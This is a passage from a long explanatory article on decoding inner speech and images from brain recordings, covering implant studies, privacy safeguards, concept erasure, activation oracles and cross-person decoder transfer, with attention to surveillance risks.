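| T16 | 52, stroke | 4 | 33% |
| T17 | 33, ALS, able to move only his eyes | 6 | Not tested |

The team started with seven short words that share no speech sounds. Participants tried to say the words aloud, mimed them, listened to them and read them silently. They also imagined them as mouth movements, in their own voice and in someone else's. In three participants, classifiers using activity from the lower part of area 6v, which controls the face and mouth, could identify the word better than chance (14.3%) in all seven conditions.

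For T12, accuracy was 97.9% when she tried to speak and 72.6% when she imagined the movements. Surprisingly, classifiers identified the words T16 heard more accurately (92.1%) than the words she tried to say (80.0%). An implant meant to decode its user's speech might therefore also pick up what other people say to the user, although telling seven words apart is far easier than following a conversation.

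The same word produced a similar pattern of activity whether the person attempted, imagined or heard it, and the patterns differed mainly in strength. When T12 imagined the movements, the patterns for different words were only about 52% as far apart as when she tried to speak. The patterns were still similar enough that a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech in all three people the team tested, so an ordinary speech implant could transcribe silent words by accident.

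### From phonemes to sentences

Every 10 or 20 milliseconds, the sentence decoder counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, a sign that nearby neurons have fired, and measures the signal's high-frequency power. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, turns these measurements into probabilities for 39 phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) and for silence. It updates these probabilities every 80 milliseconds.

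Nobody can observe when a silent speaker reaches each phoneme, so the training data contain the phonemes of a sentence but not their timing. The training method therefore treats as correct any timing that gives the right phonemes in the right order.

The decoder then finds the most likely sentence using an n-gram language model, which estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it. Suppose the network has decoded "I need" and gives the next sound a probability of 0.5 of being K and 0.4 of being G, followed by the sounds that end both "could" and "good". Based on the sounds alone, "could" is slightly more likely. But if the language model gives "good" 100 times the probability of "could" after "I need", the decoder will output "good". The Texas fMRI decoder combined its two sources of evidence in much the same way, but it did not use phonemes.

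The team trained each real-time decoder on up to an hour of inner speech, plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, T15 and T16 had error rates of 26% to 54% over three sessions. The Texas decoder's error rate for heard stories was above 92%. The comparison is rough because the Stanford participants imagined single sentences they had just read on a screen, and each large-vocabulary session tested only 15 to 29 sentences.

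The large-vocabulary decoders also kept learning during the test, using the correct text they received after decoding a sentence. This is reasonable for a medical device, whose user wants it to work, but an eavesdropper would rarely know the correct text.

Participants chose how to imagine the words. T15 ended up imagining his own mouth moving and a well-known actor's voice coming out. An unwilling person could presumably switch between styles of inner speech to confuse a decoder, though the study didn't test this.

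Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before the illness. The company has not yet published peer-reviewed data, so outsiders can't compare its accuracy with the Stanford system's.

### Memory, counting and free thought

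Kunz and colleagues tested whether the implant picks up inner speech that a participant wasn't told to produce. T12 saw three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in the same directions from memory. Many people would remember the arrows by silently repeating "up, right, up". Classifiers could decode each arrow's direction from activity in her speech area. They failed when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she copied a drawing of three connected lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. The signal therefore probably came from silent words rather than from planning the hand movement. Decoding also improved when the team told her to memorise the arrows in words instead of visually. T16 showed a weaker effect.

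In another task, T15 and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 that matched a given shape and colour. The team restricted the decoder to the words "one" to "twenty" and removed the language model's information about which number usually follows which, so that it couldn't produce a rising count by itself. The decoded numbers still rose by an average of 0.48 per position for T15 and 0.33 for T16, compared with 1 for a perfect transcript of someone counting.

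With the 125,000-word vocabulary and the usual language model, the decoder found an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16. Someone who already knew that the person was counting could roughly follow the count, but anyone else would have seen little sign of it.

Open-ended thought was much harder to decode. The team asked T15 and T16 to think of things like a favourite film quote or their morning routine, or to clear their minds. For T15, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words after the verbal prompts and 5.8 when he tried to clear his mind. For T16, the averages were 9.3 and 4.6. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team chose not to publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants were thinking.

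Better electrodes might improve these results, but only for thoughts that consist of words. Scientists disagree about what inner speech is, and some argue that much of our thinking involves no language (The New York Times, 2025). Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may be limited to concrete verbal activities, such as counting or recalling lyrics. Those could still reveal something a person wants to hide, such as a PIN they are silently repeating.

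### The direction that separates speaking from thinking

If attempted and inner speech differed only in strength, a decoder would have trouble distinguishing a silent word from a faint attempt to say it. Kunz and colleagues found a second difference, which they call the motor-intent dimension. They had missed it at first because participants performed each kind of speech in separate blocks. Firing rates drift over a session, so a difference between blocks may be due only to drift. In a new experiment, they mixed the two kinds at random within each block.

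They averaged the recordings of all seven words for attempted speech, did the same for inner speech, and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

Each c is an average, or centroid, of 128 numbers per array. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. To remove the direction from a recording x, they computed

x′ = x − (x · v)v

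which subtracts the part of x that lies along v.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each recording consists of two numbers. Attempting to say "were" gives (5, 4), and attempting "ban" gives (5, 0). Imagining them gives (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (5, 2) for attempted speech and (1, 2) for imagined speech. They differ only in the first number, so v is (1, 0), and the first number shows whether the person is trying to speak. Removing v sets that number to zero. The second number still identifies the word, since it is above 2 for "were" and below 2 for "ban" whether the word is attempted or imagined.

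Results on the real data were similar. With the direction removed, classifiers identified the word about as well as before but confused attempting a word with imagining it much more often. In T15, the difference between attempted and inner speech was larger than the differences between words. In the other three participants, these differences were about the same size. The motor-intent dimension was also present in T17, who can move only his eyes, so it doesn't depend on sound or visible mouth movements.

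Interpretability researchers also subtract one average from another to find a "cat direction" in a model's activations. There is no sign that Kunz and colleagues took the idea from AI research, and it is simple enough that both fields could have arrived at it separately.

### Training a decoder to ignore inner speech

Kunz and colleagues trained the recurrent network to distinguish attempted speech from inner speech, rather than using the motor-intent direction itself as a filter. They labelled attempted sentences with their phonemes and inner sentences as silence. This method, which they call "imagery-silenced" training, largely preserved accuracy on attempted speech and effectively prevented output during inner speech. Even a single decoded phoneme anywhere in an inner sentence counted as a failure.

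The team ran this test only on stored recordings, and the inner speech consisted of sentences participants were told to imagine, using 50 common words. The network may respond differently to spontaneous inner speech. Silently rehearsing an angry reply, for example, might be closer to attempting to speak than calmly imagining a sentence from a screen.

The safeguard requires recordings of inner speech that an eavesdropper could also use to train a decoder. If an engineer labels the inner sentences with phonemes instead of silence, the network learns to decode them. The team trained such a decoder on these sentences for comparison.

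### A silent password

A device meant to decode inner speech can't just ignore it, so the team gave T12 a password. The decoder produced no text until it detected her silently saying "chittychittybangbang", which people rarely think by accident. In a real-time test with 40 sentences, each presented once with the password and once without, the system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials.

The password was easier to detect in the test than it would be in daily life. It began half of the test sentences, and the team had set the language model to expect that proportion. A person who wears an implant all day might use the password a few dozen times among thousands of silent remarks. Even a low rate of false detections could then unlock the device more often than the user does. After unlocking, the word error rate was 43%, compared with 24% in T12's session a year earlier without a password.

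The password limits what the device displays rather than what it decodes. The software has to decode everything to detect the password, and then discards the rest. Anyone who controls the software could save that text instead, so the password protects the user only if the manufacturer and anyone else with access leave it in place. A law could require them to do so.

### Erasing information from neural data

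It would be safer to remove private information from the recordings before storing or sharing them. Interpretability researchers have developed methods for this, called concept erasure. These methods change a network's activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a chosen property, such as gender, while keeping as much other information as possible.

Researchers have applied one of these methods to brain recordings. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks trained on large collections of EEG, whose outputs can reveal which person a recording came from. It uses LEACE, a method from 2023 that finds the smallest change after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than chance. With X as the network's outputs and Z as the labels saying who each person is, LEACE removes the directions spanned by

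WΣ_XZ, where W = Σ_XX^(−1/2)

Σ_XX describes how the outputs vary together, and multiplying the outputs by W makes them vary equally in every direction. Σ_XZ describes how the outputs vary with identity. The method removes every direction in which people's average outputs differ, much as Kunz and colleagues removed the single direction between two averages.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, removing the motor-intent direction left attempted speech at 4 and 0 and inner speech at 3 and 1. Both average 2, so no single cut-off separates them. But a classifier that measures distance from the average gets every case right, because attempted speech is always 2 away and inner speech 1 away. Kunz and colleagues suspected something similar in their data, where decoding stayed fairly accurate after the removal, possibly because inner speech is weaker. *The Identity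 Trap in EEG Foundation Models* therefore also tests the erased outputs with a small nonlinear network, to measure how much identity information is left.

Erasing identity can also destroy useful information. If every recording from a patient has the same diagnosis, LEACE also removes the average difference between sick and healthy people, because that difference is part of what distinguishes individuals. A hospital that used LEACE to make recordings anonymous could not then diagnose the patients from them with a linear classifier.

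*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) found a similar tradeoff when comparing several methods on artificial data and on word and text embeddings. The linear methods, including LEACE, kept most of the useful information but did not fully remove the concept. The nonlinear methods erased the concept more thoroughly but lost much of the other information.

Other researchers alter the EEG signal itself. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, added small disturbances that made it much harder for classifiers to identify the user, the user's gender or their experience with brain-computer interfaces, while only slightly reducing accuracy on the interface's main task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*, altered training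 data from six datasets so that models trained on it could not learn to recognise individuals. The method offers less protection against someone who can already train on unaltered recordings of the same people.

These projects hide facts about a person, such as who they are. Hiding what the person is silently saying would be harder, at least with linear methods. Attempted and inner speech use similar patterns for the same word, so removing the directions that distinguish silent words would also remove much of what the implant needs to decode intended ones. Erasing the motor-intent direction would remove what the decoder needs to distinguish private words from intended ones. A filter could instead use that direction to discard stretches of recording in which the user isn't trying to speak. The filter would have to run inside the implant to protect the user from whoever receives the data.

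### Patching a speech decoder

Interpretability researchers can also study the decoder itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applied activation patching to a network that turns brain recordings into sound. The recordings came from one person with electrodes deep in the brain, who spoke sentences aloud, mimed them and imagined them. In the network, a convolutional layer looks for short patterns in the signal and passes 64 channels to a three-layer recurrent network. The recurrent network predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time.

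The researchers scored each prediction by its correlation with the correct spectrogram. They then ran the decoder on an imagined sentence, but replaced one layer's activations with those from the same sentence spoken aloud. They also tried other combinations.

| Input | Activations from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | Spoken (no patching) | 0.752 |
| Imagined | Imagined (no patching) | 0.725 |
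| Mimed | Mimed (no patching) | 0.569 |
| Imagined | Spoken | 0.954 |
| Mimed | Spoken | 0.954 |
| Imagined | Mimed | 0.534 |
| Spoken | Imagined | 0.177 |

Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that imagined speech is harder to decode mainly because of how the decoder organises information, not because the signal is worse. The experiments that replaced a layer's entire output can't support this, because the later layers then received nothing from the imagined recording and the decoder was decoding the spoken one. That would explain why imagined and mimed sentences reached exactly the same score.

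It leaves another puzzle, because the patched score should then equal 0.752, the score for unpatched spoken sentences, and patching imagined activations into spoken sentences should score 0.725. The patched runs may have used a different decoder, or sentences from the decoder's training data.

Replacing only part of a layer is more informative. The researchers kept 16 of the 64 channels from the matching spoken sentence and filled the others with activations from a different sentence. The correlation was 0.666 with 16 channels selected by earlier tests and 0.564 with 16 random ones, so the selected channels apparently carry more than their share of the information about the sentence. Both correlations were below the 0.725 that the decoder reached on imagined speech without any patching. Replacing single units had little effect. Replacing several of the most influential units together improved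 the output, but replacing too many made it worse.

The decoder that Kunz and colleagues trained to ignore inner speech might be a better subject for this kind of analysis. They compared only its outputs, which shows that it leaves out silent words but not how. It may discard the words early on, or it may identify their phonemes and suppress them in the last layer. In the second case, someone with access to the decoder could recover the words by training a linear probe on an earlier layer. Interpretability methods could therefore be used to check whether the decoder protects the user's privacy.

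### What brain stimulation could add

Maghsoudi and Mishra changed the decoder's activations but did not intervene on the participant's brain. The closest equivalent for a brain is electrical stimulation, which can provide evidence that decoding alone can't. If a current applied to one spot stops a person from speaking, that is evidence that the area, or something connected to it, takes part in speech.

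Stimulation might also help explain the motor-intent dimension. Kunz and colleagues suggest that activity along this dimension could be what lets a planned word become a movement, though they mention other explanations, such as inner speech being too weak to trigger movement. A direct test would use stimulation to shift activity along this dimension while the person imagines a word, and check whether the muscles respond.

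An experimenter with a few dozen electrodes can't set the pattern of firing across a population of neurons as precisely as activation patching sets a network's activations. The experimenter chooses the place, strength and timing of each pulse of current, but the pulse excites many cells and passing nerve fibres around the electrode, and these in turn affect other cells.

Stimulation would add little for someone who only wants to read thoughts, since a decoder needs only a reliable sign of them.

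### Feeding recordings into a language model

In December 2026 researchers at RuxyTrace reported an experiment that looks more like a direct transfer of interpretability methods. Antipov (2026) describes in *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* ("Your thoughts are no longer only yours") how they fed the Stanford recordings into Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. They trained a small network, or adapter, to turn the readings from 128 electrodes into numbers that went directly into the 18th of Qwen's 28 layers. They left Qwen unchanged and did not decode phonemes or words in a separate step first.

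The system reproduced 21 of 100 imagined sentences exactly, including "I need my glasses", and got one word wrong in another 23. On average it got about half the words right. When the researchers substituted brain recordings from other sentences, none of the output matched the original exactly. This control matters because a good language model could guess some everyday sentences from a vocabulary of only 50 words. Unlike this system, the Llama-based fMRI decoder that Suvakovic and colleagues built did equally well without any brain data.

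The recordings probably came from T12, who has 128 electrodes across two arrays in the precentral gyrus and was the only participant to test the password. The conventional Stanford decoder had a word error rate of 24% for her with the same vocabulary, or 43% in the password session. If Qwen got about half the words right, its error rate was probably around 50%, which is between slightly more and about twice as many errors as the conventional decoder made. The comparison isn't exact because the Stanford decoder was also trained on T12's attempted speech and worked in real time, and the test sentences may have differed.

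The password also worked less well in RuxyTrace's system, which was correct in 85% of trials, compared with almost 99% for the Stanford system. It stayed locked in all 33 trials where it should have, but unlocked in only 35 of the 47 where it should have opened, so its errors were all on the side of privacy.

Better processing of the brain signal may help more than a larger language model. In *Decoding Inner Speech with an End-to-End Brain-to-Text Neural Interface*, Zhang, He and colleagues first trained an encoder, the part of the decoder that processes neural activity, on recordings from several tasks and more than one species. This training carried over to both attempted and imagined speech. The encoder set a new record for accuracy when combined with an ordinary n-gram language model.

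RuxyTrace also tested whether Qwen could identify a sentence's meaning without first writing the sentence out. Qwen chose the correct description out of four 62% of the time when it wrote out the sentence first, but only 25% of the time, the same as chance, when it didn't. So the brain data apparently helped Qwen produce words, and Qwen then inferred the meaning from its own text.

The location of the electrodes may explain this. The motor cortex prepares the sounds and movements of speech, and a signal about phonemes need not contain the meaning of the sentence in a form that Qwen can use. The adapter's training may also be the cause, if it covered only transcription and not other questions about the same input. Training an adapter on questions about meaning, and testing it on new sentences, would help distinguish the two explanations.

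### How close this comes to an activation oracle

The experiment resembles recent work on activation oracles, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) defines as models trained to answer arbitrary questions, in ordinary language, about a language model's activations. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word from the model's activations. In another, the oracle had to detect that further training had made a model misaligned. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way.

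An oracle is usually a copy of the model it examines, with a small set of added weights that researchers train. They reserve some positions in the oracle's prompt and insert one activation vector at each, in place of a word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) inserts all the vectors at a single layer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) inserts activations from every layer of the examined model into the matching layers of the oracle.

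RuxyTrace likewise inserted vectors that did not come from text into the middle of a language model and had the model put them into words. The main difference is that RuxyTrace's adapter had to learn a translation from scratch, because Qwen and T12's motor cortex do not represent information in the same way. An oracle built from a copy of the original model starts with largely the same features in the same directions, so it can already interpret the activations it receives to some extent. According to Antipov, learning the translation takes about a thousand recordings from the person whose speech is being decoded. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained its oracle on 22.6 million tokens.

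It is doubtful whether this counts as a transfer of interpretability methods to brain decoding. Developers have long used adapters to feed images and sound into language models, and RuxyTrace could have come from that work. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* itself describes activations as an additional kind of input alongside text. The two lines of work may have a common origin.

A true brain oracle would answer questions like "Is this person afraid?" or "Do they recognise this face?" and could be much more useful for surveillance than a transcript. It would inherit the known weaknesses of activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle can fail to report a concept that is present, so "No sign of fear" would be poor evidence that someone was calm.

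Oracles can also give confident but uninformative answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also cites work showing that a model's written confidence can be almost useless for predicting whether its answer is correct, even when a linear probe on its hidden states can predict correctness. One remedy is to ask the oracle several times and keep only answers that mostly agree, but a consistently biased oracle would pass that check.

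Researchers can often check an oracle's answers, because they built the model and know which secret word they gave it. For a brain oracle, they would need many recordings labelled with what a person was feeling or thinking at the time. For most thoughts, only the person could provide those labels, and they would have to be willing and able to report their thoughts accurately.

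## Moving a decoder to a person who did not train it

The Texas decoder and the Stanford speech implants were trained on recordings of the people whose words they decoded, which makes them poor tools for surveillance. Each person must willingly spend hours training such a decoder, so nobody can use it on them secretly, and decoding a thousand people would require persuading all of them. This protection would be much weaker if someone could train a decoder on paid volunteers and then adapt it to a stranger with a few minutes of data.

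### An hour of silent films

In February 2025 Tang and Huth published a way to adapt the Texas decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans instead of 16 hours. They had a medical reason. Huth explains in Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* that people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs language, often have trouble understanding speech as well as producing it, so a decoder may not be able to learn from their responses to podcasts. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that the new person can watch short silent films instead, such as Pixar shorts.

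In an earlier conference paper, *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) scanned three people and treated each in turn as the new person, with the other two as references. They trained decoders in the usual way on each reference's responses to ten hours of stories. All three people also watched the same 70 minutes of silent films. The researchers used the responses to the films to fit a converter, a linear model that predicts the activity of each voxel in a reference brain from many voxels in the new person's brain.

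When the new person later heard a story, the converter used each scan to estimate the scan a reference participant would have produced, and that participant's decoder turned the estimate into text. Tang and Huth combined the predictions from both reference participants' decoders to reduce the effect of one brain's peculiarities.

Tang and Huth scored the decoded text by how closely its meaning matched the story. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. Decoders trained on other people scored 9.2 when they fitted the converter on 70 minutes of stories and 8.3 when they fitted it on the films. The film version kept 54% of the margin over chance with about 12% of the data. These scores measure how clearly the text beats chance, not how many words it gets right. In the printed examples, the decoders trained on other people recovered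 the meaning less precisely and less consistently than the person's own decoder.

Borrowed decoders beat decoders trained only on the new person's data when both used the same amount of data from that person. The researchers tested amounts from 8 minutes up to about two hours of stories or one hour of films. However, each participant had already spent more than ten hours lying still in a scanner, and a first-time participant would probably provide noisier data.

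### Fitting one brain to another

Put the new person's responses to the film in a table G, with a row for each scan and a column for each voxel, and a reference participant's responses to the same film in a table R. The converter W minimises

‖R − GW‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is the same ridge regression that the Texas team used for its encoding models, but the input is one person's brain activity instead of the features of a story.

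Suppose each brain has two voxels. A scene full of people evokes (1, 1) in the new person and (2, 0) in the reference participant. A scene of an empty landscape evokes (1, −1) and (0, 2). Without a penalty, the regression predicts the first reference voxel as the sum of the new person's two voxels and the second as their difference. (A penalty of λ = 1 would shrink all the weights by a third.) If the new person's response to a story is (3, 1), the converter predicts (4, 2) for the reference participant, whose decoder decodes this as a story mostly about people with some landscape. The converter works even though neither of the new person's voxels responds only to people.

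The same formula can map one language model's activations to another's. G then holds the first model's activations for a set of sentences, and R holds the second model's for the same set. Researchers can use a million sentences for this, whereas seventy minutes of film gives only about 2,100 scans. A brain converter that takes thousands of voxels as input therefore has more weights for each output voxel than scans to fit them, so it depends heavily on the penalty.

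Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, ran the alignment in the opposite direction, predicting the new person's voxels from the references' voxels. If β_R is the references' encoding model and γ is this converter, the new person's encoding model is

β = β_R γ

Researchers use the hours of stories to model how the reference participants' voxels respond to meaning, and the short alignment session to learn how the new person's voxels relate to theirs. In four participants, the resulting models were more accurate than models trained on the same small amount of the new person's data. They also improved with more reference participants and with more data from each. Whoever owns the decoder can therefore make it fit a new person better without collecting more data from that person.

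Other people's data seem to help only when the person's own data are scarce. For images, *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment* (Thual and colleagues, 2025) found that aligning a person's brain responses with other people's beat single-person decoding when there were less than 100 minutes of data from that person. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which had 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, concludes that collecting more data per person is more effective than adding people. Surveillance would normally involve targets with little data, the situation in which other people's data help most.

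### A vector for every voxel

Tang and Huth's converter works only if the new person and the reference participants have seen or heard the same things. The simplest approach to decoding images also requires shared stimuli. To apply one participant's decoder to several other people, *Through their eyes* used ridge regression on 952 images that they had all seen.

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) presents an image decoder from the Weizmann Institute that doesn't need shared images. Like BrainExplore, the decoder uses the Natural Scenes Dataset. It learns a vector of 512 numbers for each of a person's roughly 40,000 voxels. The vector describes what the voxel does, such as responding to colour in one corner of the picture or to faces anywhere. The idea comes from an earlier encoding model, described in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (2024).

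To decode a scan, Brain-IT multiplies each voxel's reading by the voxel's vector. It also groups the voxels by function into 128 clusters and combines the results within each cluster into a single vector. Suppose a cluster has two voxels with readings of 2 and 1 and vectors, shortened here to two numbers each, of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying gives (2, 0) and (1, 1), and if both voxels count equally, the combined vector is the average of these, (1.5, 0.5). The rest of the network receives only the 128 combined vectors, so it doesn't matter that another person has a different number of voxels in different places.

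A transformer uses the combined vectors to predict two descriptions of the picture, one of its rough layout and colours and one of its content. The first description provides a blurry starting image, which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) refines to fit the second.

Brain-IT uses the same 128 clusters and the same network after them for everyone, but each person has their own voxel vectors. Beliy and colleagues therefore adapt it to someone new by learning only that person's voxel vectors. This still requires learning about 20 million numbers from as few as 450 fMRI samples in 15 minutes. It works partly because the fixed network rules out most combinations of those numbers, and partly because the team adds synthetic responses, as in BrainExplore, from an encoding model fitted to the new person.

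In the table, pixel correlation measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original picture pixel by pixel. Identification is how often the reconstruction is more similar to the original than to a different picture, as measured with CLIP. Guessing would score 50%. MindEye2 is an earlier decoder.

| Decoder | Data from the new person | Tested on | Pixel correlation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
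| MindEye2 | 1 hour | Four people | 0.195 | 79.2% |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | Four people | 0.322 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | Four people | 0.331 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | Four people | 0.386 | 96.4% |
| Brain-IT | 15 minutes | Participant 1 | 0.336 | 91.3% |
| Brain-IT | 30 minutes | Participant 1 | 0.378 | 93.3% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | Participant 1 | 0.396 | 94.7% |

With an hour of data, Brain-IT did about as well as MindEye2 did with 40 hours. The 15-minute result is impressive but comes from one person, whose recordings seem to be unusually good. Brain-IT's one-hour score was 0.396 for this participant, compared with an average of 0.331 for all four.

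Choosing between two pictures is also an easy test, as Beliy and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared each reconstruction with 1,000 pictures, Brain-IT's reconstructions for the first participant most resembled the correct one 39% of the time. Brain-IT sometimes gets only the content or only the layout right, and these failures can mislead because the diffusion model still makes a realistic picture.

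*Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes BrainCoDec, a newer system that avoids retraining by using in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. Language models do this when a user shows them a few solved problems. BrainCoDec takes 200 pictures and a new person's responses to them, infers what each voxel responds to, and then combines the voxels to work out what the person saw during a new scan. It ranked the right picture first out of 907 in 22.7% of cases and in the top five in 54%. It also worked on recordings from a different scanner. Although the software needs no retraining, the new person still has to look at 200 pictures in a scanner, up to three times each.

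### Translating without matching examples

All of these methods require the analyst to know what the new person was looking at or listening to during the alignment session. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, suggests that this knowledge might not always be necessary. It holds that as AI models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world despite differences in design, training data and type of input.

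If two systems arrange their representations in the same shape, someone could match the representations by shape alone. Suppose one model places "dog" and "cat" 1 unit apart, "dog" and "tax" 4 apart, and "cat" and "tax" 3.5 apart. A second model has three unlabelled points, with X and Y 4 apart, Y and Z 1 apart, and X and Z 3.5 apart. The distances match only if Y is "dog", Z is "cat" and X is "tax". If all the distances were equal, every matching would fit and the method would fail.

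Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with real models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage. Their system, vec2vec, receives a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, made from different texts. It learns a translation in each direction, F₁ and F₂, through a shared space.

Part of the training is adversarial. A second network tries to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. That isn't enough on its own, because the translator could turn texts about dogs into embeddings about tax as long as the whole collection looked right. Vec2vec therefore also has to keep passages that were similar before translation similar afterwards, and to return each embedding to its starting point after a round trip, by minimising

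‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

When Jha and colleagues left out either requirement, the share of embeddings matched correctly fell from 91% to zero for the pair of models they tested.

When the full method translated embeddings between two models built on different base networks, the result was closest to the correct embedding, out of 8,192 candidates, in 82% to 100% of cases. The researchers then treated one model as unknown and tried to recover information from its embeddings. For some pairs of models, they extracted some information about as many as 80% of a set of company emails, according to an AI judge. Someone who stole a database of embeddings could therefore learn about the original documents without access to them or to the model.

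The equivalent for brains would be a serious threat to privacy. Someone with a large set of unlabelled recordings of a person's brain activity could translate them into the space of a brain or an AI model that researchers already know how to decode. They could do this without knowing or asking what the person had been looking at.

But vec2vec has limits even on artificial networks, which have no measurement noise. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, accuracy fell to 1%, compared with 81% at 50,000. Accuracy was also much lower, at most 35%, when the researchers translated into the space of CLIP, which learned partly from images. On medical records, which differ a lot from the questions and encyclopedia text vec2vec learned from, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different base networks.

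The hypothesis may also be too strong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks, even when their representations do not converge. One remedy is to repeatedly shuffle which inputs are paired, recompute the score each time, and count only the excess over the shuffled scores. After this correction, models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but there was little evidence that they agreed on the overall arrangement of inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret. If brains and models share only local neighbourhoods, an analyst might be able to tell that two recordings have similar meanings but not what those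 meanings are.

### Trying unpaired translation on brains

Within a year, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied the idea to brain recordings. Rishi Jha worked on both projects. The paper used fMRI from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each person had seen about 9,000 pictures that none of the others saw, and had seen each picture up to three times.

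The team first trained a separate encoder for each person to produce similar vectors for different viewings of the same picture, which removed a lot of noise. Given the response to one viewing, the team could find another viewing of the same picture among 515 candidates 7% of the time with the ordinary fMRI data and 82% of the time with the encoder's output.

Next, they grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched the clusters of two people by their pattern of similarities, as in the example with "dog", "cat" and "tax". The matched clusters gave a rough set of pairs, from which they computed the rotation R that minimises

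‖ZₛR − Zₜ‖²

Here Zₛ holds the first person's vectors and Zₜ their estimated matches in the second person's space. The team then used the rotated vectors to find better matches and repeated the process. The team allowed both rotations and reflections, which don't stretch the set of points, so the mapping has far less freedom than vec2vec's networks. This may be why thousands of pictures were enough here, while 10,000 embeddings were too few for vec2vec.

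The team tested the result on 515 pictures that all eight people had seen and that were not used in training. They translated one person's response to a picture and checked whether the closest response in the other person was to the same picture.

| How the team connected two people | Right picture out of 515 |
|---|---|
| No alignment, simplified fMRI data | 0.7% |
| Through the features of an AI model | 35–48% |
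| Rotation without shared pictures | 78% |
| Same, with all eight people in one space | 82% |
| Ridge regression with shared pictures | 89% |

Shared pictures therefore helped, but less than one might expect. The team also predicted one person's voxel readings from another person's translated vectors. The average correlation was 0.350, compared with 0.431 when the vectors and readings came from the same person.

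This is good evidence that people's visual responses have much the same shape, but weaker evidence that AI models share that shape. When the team mapped models to brains using known pairs of pictures and responses, the best model identified the right picture 51% of the time with ridge regression. With a map that couldn't stretch the space freely, the best result was 29%. Unpaired translation needs similar shapes, so translating directly between a model and a brain without known pairs would probably be harder. The team did not try it.

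Marcos-Manchón and colleagues point out that some of the agreement between people may also come from the method, since each person's encoder had the same design and training objective. They don't know whether the approach would work with noisier recordings, smaller datasets or more complex mental tasks. The encoder needed the three viewings of each picture to learn what to treat as noise, but spontaneous thoughts don't repeat on a schedule.

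Differences between individuals could be another obstacle. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* attributes them to anatomy, development, experience and the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Visual decoders may be easier to transfer, because much of the visual system follows the layout of the visual field in everyone. Memories and opinions depend more on a person's life. Even if two people represented them in the same way, one might think mostly about her children and the other about his debts, and the two sets of recordings would then have different shapes. Vec2vec's drop in accuracy on medical records suggests that a mismatch in content alone can make the method fail.

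*The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) describes an attempt at an even harder task, reconstructing pictures from a new person's scans with no earlier data from that person. If this became reliable, the alignment session would be unnecessary, and the scan would be the only step that still depended on that person.

### What the new person still has to do

Adapting the Texas decoder still requires the new person to lie in a scanner and pay attention to the films. Tang and Huth say that collecting the alignment data takes cooperation. Someone who closes their eyes or keeps moving provides little data that a converter can use. A person can also still resist the decoder after the training, according to Airhart.

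Brain-IT and BrainCoDec also need the target person to look at pictures, and they need a record of which picture each response belongs to. Unpaired translation doesn't need that record, but its participants had to look at thousands of pictures over many sessions. In its current form, it takes far more of the target's time than the other two methods.

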